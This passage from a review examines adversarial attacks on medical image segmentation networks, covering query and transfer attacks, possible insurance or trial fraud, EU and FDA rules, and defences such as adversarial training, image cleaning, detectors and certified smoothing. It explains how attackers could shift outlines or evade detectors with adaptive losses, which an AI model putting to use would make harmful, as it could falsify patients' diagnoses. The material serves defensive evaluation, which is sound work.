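A query-based attack needs no parameters, only patience. Cui, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *DEAttack*, used differential evolution, a search method that improves a whole set of candidate solutions at once. In an attack, each candidate is a list of pixels and their new values. The method builds a new candidate v from three existing ones,

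v = a + F · (b − c)

and keeps it if it harms the mask more than the candidate it would replace. With F = 0.5 and pixel values of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.60 for a, b and c, the new value is 0.55. The differences between candidates shrink as the candidates become more alike, so the search takes large steps at first and small ones later.

According to Dong and colleagues, the attack changes only about 1% of pixels, which would be about 655 in a 256 × 256 image. It saves time by selecting sensitive regions in advance and taking the new colours from the original image. The search can still require many queries, because each new candidate needs one. A set of 50 candidates that evolves for 100 rounds would need 5,000 queries. Cui and colleagues report better results than gradient-based attacks, but an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels isn't directly comparable with one that makes tiny changes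 to all of them.

Dong and colleagues also describe the Improved Adaptive Square Attack, published in 2022 by a different group from the one behind the pancreas study. An ordinary square attack changes randomly placed squares of the image by the full perturbation budget and keeps the changes that make the output worse. The improved version uses the network's responses to choose where and how to sample, and concentrates on the foreground. A 2022 patent from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, *Black box attack method of medical image segmentation neural network*, appears to cover the same idea. Its method minimizes the expected Dice score of the foreground within a per-pixel limit, and uses the image's label to find the foreground. If a lesion fills 2% of an image, most randomly chosen pixels fall outside it, so knowing where the lesion is saves many queries.

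Dong and colleagues say that this attack needs "a few queries" but give no number. *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation* (2024) also says the attack reduces the number of queries, and mentions another group's checkerboard-like perturbation, which needs none.

In the thyroid study, Dietrich and McShannon's speckle attack used 500 queries per image, in 50 rounds of 10 candidates, and lowered mean Dice by 0.29. Each query returned only a mask, but a mask is far more informative than a classifier's yes or no because the attacker can tell from it whether a change has moved the border by even a few pixels.

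They suggest that cloud platforms could give this kind of access to legitimate users or anyone with a low-level account. They also note that request limits would slow the attack. At one scan every ten minutes, 500 queries would take three and a half days, and 500 nearly identical images of one patient would be easy to find in a log.

The speckle and square attacks are designed to reduce the predicted mask's overlap with the correct one. A fraudster could instead try to increase its overlap with a false mask, but neither result shows how many queries that would take.

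### Chosen outlines without the parameters

The chest X-ray study by Bortsova and colleagues is the most direct test of whether an attacker without access to a network's parameters can make it produce a chosen outline. They tried to make a network outline the heart as a heart symbol while leaving its masks of the lungs and collarbones correct. They chose this absurd shape because no network would produce it by accident.

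The test favoured the attacker because the surrogate had the same architecture and training procedure as the target network. Each network learned from 100 images, 77 of which they shared. Bortsova and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD per image and tested the attacks on 20 images. The table gives their noise levels converted to grey levels out of 255 and shows the smaller of two symbols. Without an attack, the target network's mean IoU with the expert's masks was 90.3%.

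| Largest change in grey levels | Untargeted transfer: IoU with expert's masks | White-box: IoU with heart symbol | Targeted transfer: IoU with heart symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 87.4% | 88.0% | 34.3% |
| 2.6 | 84.2% | 96.9% | 35.3% |
| 5.1 | 74.7% | 97.8% | 36.8% |
| 10.2 | 45.5% | 98.4% | 41.2% |
| 20.4 | 12.7% | 98.6% | 28.9% |

The targeted transfer attack failed at every noise level. The symbol lies in the middle of the real heart and has an IoU of about 34% with it anyway, so an IoU of 34% doesn't show partial success. When the white-box attack made the network produce the symbol almost perfectly, the IoU between the network's mask and the expert's outline of the heart was also 34%. Stronger noise didn't help, because at 20.4 grey levels the network's masks lost any coherent shape.

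Untargeted transfer did work, but only with strong noise of about 10 grey levels, which halved the IoU. Bortsova and colleagues describe changes of 5 grey levels as subtle, whereas Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues could see changes of 2.6 grey levels on lower-resolution chest X-rays. Neither study asked radiologists. The X-ray segmentation study judged visibility only at the default brightness and contrast, and a radiologist who adjusts these settings might notice more.

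An attacker who has the model's parameters, however, can make the small changes that fraud requires. In another experiment, Bortsova and colleagues resized single organs in the mask by changing the image by at most 5.1 grey levels. The resulting masks matched the target with an IoU of 98.8% when they shrank the heart by a factor of 0.8, and 99.4% when they enlarged it by 1.2. Doctors usually regard a ratio of heart width to chest width above 0.5 as a sign of an enlarged heart. If the factor applies to width, shrinking a 15 cm heart by 0.8 in a chest 28 cm wide would lower the ratio from 0.54 to 0.43.

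Larger changes were harder to make. An attack meant to enlarge the left lung by a factor of 1.8 reached an IoU of only 78.3%, because the mask often failed to spread into areas that look nothing like lung, such as the air around the body. Shrinking a collarbone often caused the lung's mask to close around it, which a careful reader could spot.

Bortsova and colleagues conclude that the risk is limited where attackers can't know the exact parameters. Their results support this for targeted attacks with ordinary PGD. They did not try the more advanced transfer methods they mention, and 20 images and one surrogate are not much evidence. Hanif and colleagues' compression attack transferred well between volumetric models, but it was untargeted.

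The choice of surrogate can also greatly change the result. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues studied this for classifiers, with image changes of at most 2.6 grey levels. Their retinal classifiers had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86 without an attack. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Surrogate | AUC under attack |
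|---|---|
| Same architecture, same training images | 0.44 |
| Same architecture, other patients | 0.56 |
| Same architecture, other patients, half as many images | 0.75 |
| Different architecture, other patients, half as many images | 0.80 |

A vendor with private training data is therefore harder to imitate, but starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, can undo this advantage. Many developers do this. When target and surrogate shared both this starting point and an architecture, the attack lowered the retinal AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, so the target ranked practically every diseased eye below every healthy one. The effect was weaker on chest X-rays, and in the main experiment pretraining made transfer harder on pathology slides. Segmentation networks often contain pretrained encoders too, but the study didn't test them.

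Computing power is hardly an obstacle, since Dietrich and McShannon trained their U-Net in 26 minutes on one graphics card. An attacker's main difficulty is obtaining similar scans with expert masks.

### Checks by clinicians and easier kinds of fraud

In radiotherapy, clinicians normally review and correct the outlines before anyone plans the treatment. This review would catch a scattered mask but not an outline that is 0.65 mm off, because experts' own outlines differ by more than that. Finlayson and colleagues make a similar point about diagnosis, where an attacker can choose borderline cases on which specialists disagree.

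A dishonest insider usually has simpler options that require no knowledge of the segmentation network. Contouring programs let users redraw an outline by hand, and someone who can overwrite a scan in the archive can often change the mask or the written report as well.

An adversarial example is useful mainly to a person who supplies the scan while somebody else runs the software and trusts its result. An insurer that checks claims with its own program could be deceived this way, as could a laboratory that measures tumours for a drug trial. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues recommend that before any system goes into use, developers ask whether its users have a motive to manipulate the output and whether they could change the input without anyone noticing. Users of a contouring program in a hospital's own radiotherapy department would rarely have such a motive.

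An attacker who controls only the scan could submit another patient's scan or paint in a tumour instead of adding adversarial noise. Finlayson and colleagues argue that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could detect a swap by comparing a new image with the patient's earlier ones. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues add that forged disease is hard to make realistic, whereas faint noise leaves the real anatomy in place. Both arguments assume that someone actually compares new images with earlier ones.

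Both papers treat fraud by adversarial example as a future possibility. The real incidents they cite are inflated bills, exposed servers and data breaches, none of which involved manipulating a network to produce a false outline. A lack of known cases would be only mildly reassuring, because staff who find a wrong mask will probably correct it and blame the software without anyone examining the pixels.

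### Adversarial examples as quality tests

Mercolli and colleagues consider adversarial examples useful even in a hospital with no attackers. They trained a U-Net to outline the liver, using a public set of CT scans from 131 patients, and it reached a Dice score of 0.857 on the test images. A single FGSM step then produced a scan that looked almost unchanged, but the U-Net's mask for it was what they call "clearly deteriorated". They conclude that a good average score does not measure how a network behaves in the worst case, and that adversarial examples can provide this missing information in a risk assessment.

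One proposal is to use adversarial examples within a method that medical physicists developed for radiotherapy. Staff map the whole clinical process, list what can go wrong at each step, trace how each failure would reach the patient, and direct their checks at the greatest risks. They usually rate each failure from 1 to 10 for frequency, severity and how likely it is to escape notice, then multiply the three numbers. Suppose two errors in a liver mask both score 2 for frequency and 7 for severity. One scatters patches across the spine and scores 2 for escaping notice, for a total of 28. The other shifts the border slightly and scores 8, for a total of 112, so the hospital should check borders first.

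Adversarial examples can show which failures are possible and what they look like, but not how often they occur. In Malik and colleagues' benchmark, an attack lowered a U-Net's Dice score over 100 times as much as random noise did. A hospital that used the loss under attack to predict routine performance would reject every network on the market. Networks can also rank differently under noise and under attack, as SegNet and the U-Net did in Paschali and colleagues' brain MRI study. For quality control, attacks that imitate uneven brightness or speckle are probably more informative than pixel noise, because scanners produce such flaws.

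Mercolli and colleagues want vendors and hospitals to share the responsibility. Vendors would document their threat model and robustness test results, and hospitals would build their own checks on that information. A vendor could do this and still follow the advice of Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, who recommend keeping a product's architecture and training data confidential so that a surrogate is harder to build. They exempt the methods and data used for evaluation.

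### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, explicitly including adversarial examples. A medical device that relies on AI counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties for such devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers must meet the more general information security requirements in the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

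Article 15 sets no perturbation budget and no minimum Dice score under attack. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which describes a hacker better than a healthcare provider who alters their own patients' scans.

In the United States, a law in force since March 2023 requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, along with a list of the software components. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends that manufacturers also submit a threat model covering the whole system, including the network around the device. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA also lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats to consider. This guidance is not binding, and the FDA, like the EU, lets manufacturers decide which attacks to test and how much lost accuracy is acceptable.

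## Defences and how they are tested

Developers can defend a segmentation network by changing how they train it, or they can clean or reject suspicious images before they reach the network. A defence is only useful if it reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary scans, which make up nearly all of the scans a hospital processes. It also has to withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows about the defence. For example, if a program blurs every image, the attacker can search for a perturbation that still works after blurring. Few of the studies below tested their defences against adaptive attacks.

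### Adversarial training

Li and colleagues retrained their pancreas network on altered scans alone, starting each perturbation at a random point within the budget and running five attack steps. Dong and colleagues used PGD to train U-Nets that outline skin lesions on photographs and lungs on chest X-rays, then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The table compares Dice scores after ordinary and adversarial training.

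| Task | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas, CT | 87.8% | 79.1% | 2.0% | 66.0% |
| Skin lesions, photographs | 88.3% | 86.7% | 14.0% | 69.4% |
| Lungs, X-ray | 98.8% | 98.1% | 24.6% | 86.0% |

Adversarial training restored about 75% of the lost Dice score on the pancreas and on skin lesions, and 83% on lungs. It lowered the score on clean images by less than two points for skin lesions and lungs, but by almost nine for the pancreas. The standard deviation between pancreas scans rose from 7.3 to 12.1 points, so scores for some patients probably fell by far more than nine. Under attack, the retrained network scores 22 points lower on pancreas scans than the original network does on clean ones. Li and colleagues report a drop of only 13 points because they measure from the retrained network's lower clean score.

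A fixed perturbation budget may explain part of the loss of accuracy on clean scans. Li and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10.2 Hounsfield units per voxel. If a lesion is 15 units darker than the tissue around it, an attack can brighten the lesion and darken its surroundings until both look the same. A network trained on the altered scan has to learn to mark a lesion that the scan no longer shows, which could lead it to mark nonexistent lesions in clean scans. Lungs on an X-ray have far too much contrast for this to happen.

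In *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), Ma and colleagues set a separate perturbation limit for each training image. They start with a small limit and raise it gradually, but lower it for images where the perturbation becomes too strong. Dong and colleagues explain that the method rests on the hypothesis that excessively strong adversarial examples mislead training and lower accuracy on clean images. They list tests on CT and MRI with PGD and a similar iterative attack, but give no scores. The method's weakness is that images with the smallest limits get the least protection, and these probably include images with faint lesions, which are the easiest to erase.

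None of these tests used a much stronger attack than training did. Li and colleagues, for instance, used the same five-step attack for both. For an adversarially trained network, an adaptive attack is a stronger one, with more steps, restarts or several losses. Attacks like this defeated DDC-AT on photographs. The table's scores under attack are therefore upper limits on robustness.

### Training at lower cost

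Adversarial training is slow because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. With five attack steps, each update takes six passes instead of one, so a two-day training run would take twelve days. Each pass also requires more computation for volumes, since a cube 96 voxels wide contains 13.5 times as many values as a 256 × 256 pixel slice.

"Free" adversarial training avoids the extra passes. A backward pass can compute the gradient for the input along with the gradient for the parameters at little extra cost, and ordinary training makes no use of the first. The free method uses both:

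1. Add the current perturbation δ to a batch of images.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass.
3. Update the parameters θ to lower the loss, and update δ to raise it, within the limit ε.
4. Replay the same batch until it has gone through m times, then load the next one.

The perturbation therefore gets stronger with each replay, as in PGD, but the network also changes each time. To limit the total computation, developers divide the number of passes through the dataset by m. If ordinary training goes through the data 100 times, free training with m = 5 goes through it 20 times and replays each batch five times, so it still processes each image 100 times. Five-step PGD training would process each image 600 times. Free training produces a weaker attack, however, because each step uses a gradient from a slightly older version of the network.

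### AutoAttack on ten medical tasks

Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021), in *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, used free adversarial training on the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection of ten tasks with 2,633 CT and MRI volumes. The targets are organs and tumours, with 30 to 750 patients per task. Daza and colleagues designed a small network called ROG, with 2.6 million parameters, and trained one version on clean scans and another with free adversarial training (ε = 8/255, m = 5).

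They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on classifiers:

- AutoPGD (APGD), which SEA also uses, with cross-entropy.
- AutoPGD with a loss based on the differences between logits, divided by another such difference so that a network can't weaken the attack just by producing larger logits.
- FAB-T, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack, in its original black-box form.

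To extend these attacks to volumes, Daza and colleagues computed each loss voxel by voxel. They counted an attack as a success if the Dice score fell below half of the average clean score for the task. If the clean average is 0.96, the score has to fall below 0.48. An attack that moved the outline of a lesion with a 10 mm radius inward by 1 mm would remove 27% of its volume, but the Dice score would be 0.84, far too high to count as a success. For each scan, they kept the worst result of the four attacks.

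AutoPGD was much stronger than PGD. Daza and colleagues measured the area under the curve of Dice score against ε for the network trained on clean scans. Averaged over the ten tasks, the area was 0.48 for PGD and 0.30 for AutoPGD with cross-entropy. They conclude that earlier medical studies, which relied on PGD, have probably underestimated how vulnerable these networks are.

The step size may account for some of the difference. Both attacks ran for only five iterations in the main tests, and the standard version of AutoPGD starts with large steps that can reach the limit ε immediately. If PGD uses steps of 1/255, five steps can change a voxel by at most 5/255, however large ε is. Daza and colleagues also tried up to 20 iterations at 8/255, but the strongest tests on photographs use hundreds.

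FAB-T found no adversarial examples, even though the network had no defence and both versions of AutoPGD fooled it easily, so the failure reflects a weakness of the attack. FAB-T treats the boundary between two answers as approximately flat near the image. Daza and colleagues suspect that this approximation doesn't suit segmentation, where an attack's success depends on thousands of labels together. Square Attack consistently succeeded with between 500 and 5,000 queries, but took much more computing time than the others. The test therefore consisted of three working attacks, two of which used very few steps.

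Free training generally made ROG more robust, and in most tasks it did not greatly reduce accuracy on clean scans. The improvement was greater for large structures, such as the liver, and for those with clear boundaries, such as the left atrium of the heart. This fits the results above for the pancreas and lungs and suggests that small or indistinct tumours benefit least.

For comparison, Daza and colleagues attacked nnU-Net, a program that configures U-Nets automatically for each dataset and won the Decathlon. On a liver scan altered by at most 8/255, nnU-Net's mask broke into pieces and the tumour disappeared from it, while ROG's mask stayed largely intact. But nnU-Net had no adversarial training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ROG's design from that of its training.

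On the Decathlon's official clean test, ROG had a mean Dice score of 0.69 and nnU-Net 0.75. The largest gap was on lung tumours, where ROG scored 0.36 and nnU-Net 0.69. These figures don't isolate the effect of adversarial training on accuracy, because nnU-Net combines several models for each task and ROG uses one. Still, a hospital that chose ROG over nnU-Net would be accepting lower average accuracy across all its scans in exchange for protection against a rare attack.

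### Training on a different attack

Training against a stronger attack might make a network more robust. Song and colleagues tested this with their erosion attack, which starts with the pixels the network is least sure about. They trained DeepLabV3 on Pascal VOC photographs with several attacks, each using seven steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. RP-PGD, another recent attack, concentrates on objects and their borders. The scores are mean IoU.

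| Training attack | Clean | Carlini–Wagner | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 12.9% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| PGD | 65.8% | 52.6% | 38.0% | 25.1% |
| SegPGD | 67.9% | 52.3% | 36.9% | 24.6% |
| CosPGD | 66.1% | 51.6% | 37.2% | 25.1% |
| RP-PGD | 69.3% | 52.8% | 39.1% | 26.0% |
| Erosion | 71.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 26.6% |

Training with the erosion attack helps mainly on clean images, where the network scores almost six points higher than after PGD training. Against 20 steps of PGD, it scores only 1.5 points higher. The choice of training attack seems to affect performance on clean images more than robustness.

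Every defended network loses another 12 to 13 points when the attack runs for 20 steps instead of 10, so a longer attack would lower the scores further. Song and colleagues consider the erosion attack stronger than PGD, but they didn't report how their trained networks perform against it or against an ensemble of losses such as SEA. Their training combines the loss on clean images with the loss on altered ones. Networks trained on such a mix failed almost completely in tests by Halmosi and colleagues, and the same could happen to these.

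Hanif and colleagues also trained on their own attack, which adversarially compresses CT volumes. Their frequency-domain adversarial training uses both clean and adversarially compressed scans, and an additional loss penalizes differences between the frequency content of the two outputs. They report that this protects against changes to single voxels as well as compression, with a better balance between clean and attacked accuracy. It is a sensible addition to PGD training because the two attacks alter scans so differently, but it still protects only against attacks that resemble the ones used in training.

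### Defences that hide the gradient

Some defences make an attack fail without making the network robust. One is defensive distillation, which Liu and colleagues applied to brain tumours on MRI in 2021. According to Dong and colleagues, it protected better against FGSM than adversarial training did.

Distillation uses a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T, which makes the probabilities less extreme. Developers train a first network at a high temperature, then train a second one to reproduce its probabilities at the same temperature. They set T back to 1 when the second network goes into use. If the two logits at a pixel differ by 200, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.88 at T = 100. At T = 1, the probability of the wrong class is e⁻²⁰⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient at that pixel is then also zero, so FGSM cannot use it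 to choose how to change the image.

However, the decision boundary may be as close to the input as before. An attacker can divide the logits by 100 before computing the gradient, or use a loss based directly on logits. Carlini and Wagner used such a loss against classifiers, and their attack fooled distilled networks as reliably as undistilled ones. Dong and colleagues list only FGSM and two iterative versions of it among the attacks in the brain tumour study, so distillation's advantage over adversarial training may come from hidden gradients. They give no Dice scores for clean or attacked scans.

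A defence that barely loses accuracy under attack should raise suspicion. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined three changes to a U-Net in *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*. They added a module that collects context from long, narrow strips of the image. During training, they added random noise inside the network and gave it a filtered copy of the image.

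The filter uses the Haar wavelet, which describes each 2 × 2 square of pixels a, b (top) and c, d (bottom) by four numbers:

LL = (a + b + c + d) / 2

LH = (a − b + c − d) / 2

HL = (a + b − c − d) / 2

HH = (a − b − c + d) / 2

LL holds the overall brightness, LH and HL hold the differences between columns and between rows, and HH holds the diagonal pattern. The filter keeps LL, learns how much of LH and HL to keep, and sets HH to zero. If an attack changes a uniform 2×2 square of pixels from 0.50 to 0.53, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.53, only HH changes, and the filter restores 0.50 everywhere. If the attack instead makes the left column 0.53 and the right column 0.47, the change appears in LH, and at least some of it can pass through the filter. The network also receives the unfiltered image, so the diagonal pattern can still reach it.

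The table gives Dice scores on CT images of lung nodules. The attack is PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel.

| Network | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 86.7% | 37.6% |
| U-Net, adversarial training | not reported | 76.3% |
| LNG-SWR | 87.3% | 69.5% |
| LNG-SWR, adversarial training | not reported | 87.1% |

Without adversarial training, LNG-SWR scored 32 points higher than a U-Net under attack and slightly higher on clean images. In a separate test on thyroid nodules, the filter contributed little of the gain. Under PGD, the strip module raised Dice from 40.6% to 50.2%, adding the training noise raised it to 62.8%, and adding the filter raised it only to 65.4%.

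The last row is the most surprising, since the attacked network scores almost as well as the undefended one on clean images. Lu and colleagues write that adversarial training doesn't sacrifice clean accuracy, but they give no clean score for the adversarially trained network. They describe PGD's step size and budget only as "standard", so a weak attack could explain the high score under attack. Raising ε would help to check this, because an attack that can change the whole image should reduce the Dice score to zero. If the score stays above zero even then, the attack is failing and the network's robustness is unknown.

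The task was also easier than segmenting nodules in a hospital. Lu and colleagues cropped each image to within 10 pixels of the experts' outline of the nodule, so the network didn't have to find the nodule, and an attack couldn't create false ones elsewhere in the lung.

### Cleaning the image

Cleaning images is attractive because a hospital can add it to a product without retraining the network. Dong and colleagues describe a frequency refinement defence from 2020 that compresses each image much as JPEG does. It uses a quantization table redesigned to remove perturbations while limiting the loss of accuracy. Hanif and colleagues' attack uses the same operation to add perturbations.

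JPEG compression can remove ordinary adversarial noise because the noise is spread over many cosine waves. Suppose a perturbation changes each pixel of an 8 × 8 square up or down by 8 grey levels in an irregular pattern. The square's 64 DCT coefficients then change by about 8 each. Where the quantization table entry is 40, JPEG rounds every coefficient with a magnitude below 20 to zero, which removes most of the noise.

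A small lesion can disappear with it. Suppose a lesion of 2 × 2 pixels lies in the middle of an otherwise uniform square and is 20 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. Apart from the coefficient for average brightness, the largest coefficient is 17, so the same table entry removes all the others and leaves a square about one grey level brighter throughout. Dong and colleagues warn that this risk is greater in medical images than in photographs, because the part that determines the diagnosis often covers only a few pixels. An average Dice score over large organs would not reveal the loss.

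An adaptive attack can survive the same compression. If the attacker arranges the changes of 8 grey levels to match a single wave, that wave's coefficient becomes 64. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 40 raises it to 80, which corresponds to changes of 10 grey levels. The defence has then erased a visible lesion and strengthened the perturbation. An attacker can find such patterns by computing gradients through the compression, as Hanif and colleagues did.

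The developers of frequency refinement tested it on photographs of the retina and of skin lesions against ASMA, an attack that makes a model output a mask the attacker chose. ASMA is easy for a cleaning method to defeat, because many pixels only narrowly reach their target label and even a slight change to the image can switch them back. Dong and colleagues report no test of a version of ASMA designed to account for the compression. Any test against a targeted attack also needs two scores, one for overlap with the attacker's mask and one for overlap with the expert's, because a cleaned image can produce a mask that matches neither.

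Le and colleagues trained a U-Net to remove the perturbation before a second network segments the image. A white-box attacker can treat the two networks as one and compute gradients through both. Dong and colleagues list DAG and an iterative version of FGSM as the attacks in Le and colleagues' study. Dietrich and McShannon tried blurring and averaging on thyroid ultrasound, also against attacks that did not account for the defence.

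### Detecting altered images

A detector flags a suspicious image instead of correcting the mask, so that a person can outline the organ or repeat the scan. Dong and colleagues list only one detector built for medical segmentation, by Park and colleagues (2020). It analyses the image's frequencies and measures how well a network trained to reconstruct normal scans can reconstruct the image, since the network should do worse on altered scans. A second network then moves the image closer to normal scans before segmentation. Park and colleagues tested the method against DAG on MRI.

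An attacker who knows about a detector can include it in the loss. If D(x) is the detector's suspicion score, the attack raises

L(f(x + δ), y) − c · D(x + δ)

where c sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detectors for classifiers with attacks designed around them. A segmentation attacker may find this harder when the aim is a particular false outline, because the same small perturbation has to satisfy more conditions, but there is no medical experiment that measures how much harder.

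When attacks are rare, most of a detector's warnings can also be false alarms. If one scan in 10,000 is adversarial and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff will check about 100 harmless scans for every real attack. They would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A detector would be more useful to an insurer that checks only a small number of already suspicious claims.

### Blur and noise

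Medical papers also use the word "robust" for networks that cope with poor image quality. In *RobustMedSAM*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the image encoder of MedSAM with the mask decoder of RobustSAM, which had learned to handle damaged photographs. They then retrained the decoder on 35 medical datasets with 12 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, motion and speckle.

When the user marks the object with three points, RobustMedSAM achieves a mean Dice of 0.719 on damaged images, compared with 0.613 for the original SAM. When the user draws a box, RobustMedSAM scores 0.804 and MedSAM 0.801, so its advantage over MedSAM depends almost entirely on the type of prompt. Only RobustMedSAM was trained on damaged images, and its developers acknowledge that giving MedSAM the same training would make the comparison fairer.

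RobustMedSAM scores 0.620 on clean images, which is as good as SAM but ten points lower than its own score on damaged images. On one set of skin lesions, its Dice is 0.809 for clean images and 0.911 for damaged ones. During training, the segmentation loss counted only the masks for damaged images, which may be why the model works best on those images. A hospital with good scanners would therefore get the lower accuracy, although the model's developers describe the result as robustness without a loss of clean accuracy.

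A test that adds blur or random noise to scans does not search for the changes that would harm the model most. In the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, a U-Net that random noise hardly affected lost much of its accuracy under PGD. Coping with blur and noise is more useful to most hospitals than resisting attacks, because blur and noise affect scans every day, but the two abilities need separate tests.

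### Guarantees for a mask

All the defences so far could fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Certified methods instead prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the output. The most practical is randomized smoothing. A program makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, segments them all and gives each pixel its most common label. If that label appears with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ₂ norm below

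R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The program estimates p from the copies, so the guarantee itself holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

Such guarantees exist for medical masks. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), Laousy and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy images. Segmentation networks work poorly on very noisy images, so they first removed the added noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. They present their study as the first to certify medical segmentation. Two years later, Lu and colleagues list certified robustness as future work for their own method.

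The certified perturbations are small compared with those in most attacks. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.32. Changing every pixel of a 256 × 256 grey image by 8/255 gives an ℓ₂ norm of 8.0, about 25 times R. Even ASMA's perturbations, which are small in total, had average ℓ₂ norms of 2.5 on optic discs and 3.9 on skin lesions. More noise raises R but hides more of the small lesions.

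Guarantees are also weakest near the outline. Deep inside an organ, a pixel gets the same label in nearly all noisy copies of the image, but near the border the labels often differ, and the program has to leave those pixels uncertified. If the uncertified band extends 1 mm to either side of the outline of a lesion with a radius of 10 mm, the certificate allows any volume from 27% too small to 33% too large. It rules out a missing lesion or a false one elsewhere, but an attack could still make a stable tumour appear to have grown.

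## Why segmentation has been studied less than classification

In 2019, Ozbulak and colleagues called research on adversarial examples in segmentation "significantly lacking". In 2026, Dietrich and McShannon still called the subject "comparatively underexplored" in medical imaging. Neither group gave a count, but readers can make one from two tables in the survey by Dong and colleagues, which list attack and defence studies in medical imaging up to September 2024, with the task and image type of each.

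### Counting the studies

The counts below treat each row of the tables as one study. A study that covers two tasks counts once under each, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The totals could be off by one or two.

Segmentation appears in 14 of the 58 attack studies (24%) and classification in 46 (79%). Among the 70 defence studies, segmentation appears in 18 (26%) and classification in 50 (71%). Four studies in each table cover both tasks.

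| Year | Attack studies | With segmentation | Defence studies | With segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 2020 | 9 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| 2021 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 2022 | 16 | 3 | 23 | 5 |
| 2023–24 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Classification is studied about three times as often as segmentation, but segmentation is still a clear second. All other tasks, such as detecting objects or reconstructing images, appear in only 4 attack studies and 8 defence studies. The literature review in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* also describes existing studies as focusing mainly on classification and segmentation.

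A separate review, *Adversarial attacks in radiology* (Sorin, Soffer and colleagues, 2023), covered 22 studies, most of them on classification. The subject terms in Tel Aviv University's record of the review include "Chest X-ray Classification" and "Image Classification Algorithms", but not segmentation.

The tables by Dong and colleagues are incomplete, especially for recent years. They contain no segmentation study from 2023, although Hanif and colleagues published their compression attack and Laousy and colleagues published their certified masks that year. They also omit two attack studies from 2024, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues and the abdominal MRI study by Wang and Xu. Adding the three missing attack studies would raise segmentation's share for 2023–24 from 1 in 6 to 4 in 9, but a fuller search would find more classification studies too, so the true share is unknown. The tables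 also list one attack on classifiers, the Hierarchical Feature Constraint, in two rows because its developers published it twice.

### Comparison with ordinary research

Whether 24% is low depends on how common segmentation is in medical imaging. Segmentation made up 70% of the tasks in biomedical challenges held up to 2016, which makes 24% look very low. But organizers choose tasks that suit a competition. Reviews of ordinary research on one disease are a closer comparison because they count papers, and the 24% is also a share of papers.

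Three such reviews count studies by task. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* includes 213 studies. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* includes 48 on tears in the wall of the body's main artery. *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning for the Detection and Segmentation* includes 41 on thyroid nodules.

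| Field | Studies | With segmentation | With classification, detection or diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours on MRI | 213 | 47% | 56% |
| Aortic dissection | 48 | 58% | 58% |
| Thyroid nodules | 41 | 34% | 66% |
| Adversarial attacks | 58 | 24% | 79% |
| Adversarial defences | 70 | 26% | 71% |

Segmentation is less common in adversarial research than in any of the three fields, but only slightly less common than in thyroid research. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because outlines are useful for all three diseases. A review of pneumonia or diabetic retinopathy would probably include far fewer segmentation papers. The thyroid and aorta reviews also selected papers on these particular tasks, so they can't show how common other tasks are.

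The gap also depends heavily on the type of image. The next table groups the studies in Dong and colleagues' survey by the three main image types in radiology. A study that uses several types counts under each. If such a study also covers several tasks, the survey's tables don't show which images belong to which task.

| Type of image | Attack studies | With segmentation | Defence studies | With segmentation |
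|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 11 | 6 | 22 | 11 |
| CT | 15 | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| X-ray | 31 | 4 | 31 | 6 |

About half of the adversarial studies that use MRI include segmentation, about the same share as in the brain tumour review. In this small sample, MRI segmentation has received a proportional share of attention. X-rays account for much of the gap, because more than half of the attack studies use them and few of those involve segmentation masks. Without the X-ray studies, segmentation would make up 37% of attack studies and 31% of defence studies.

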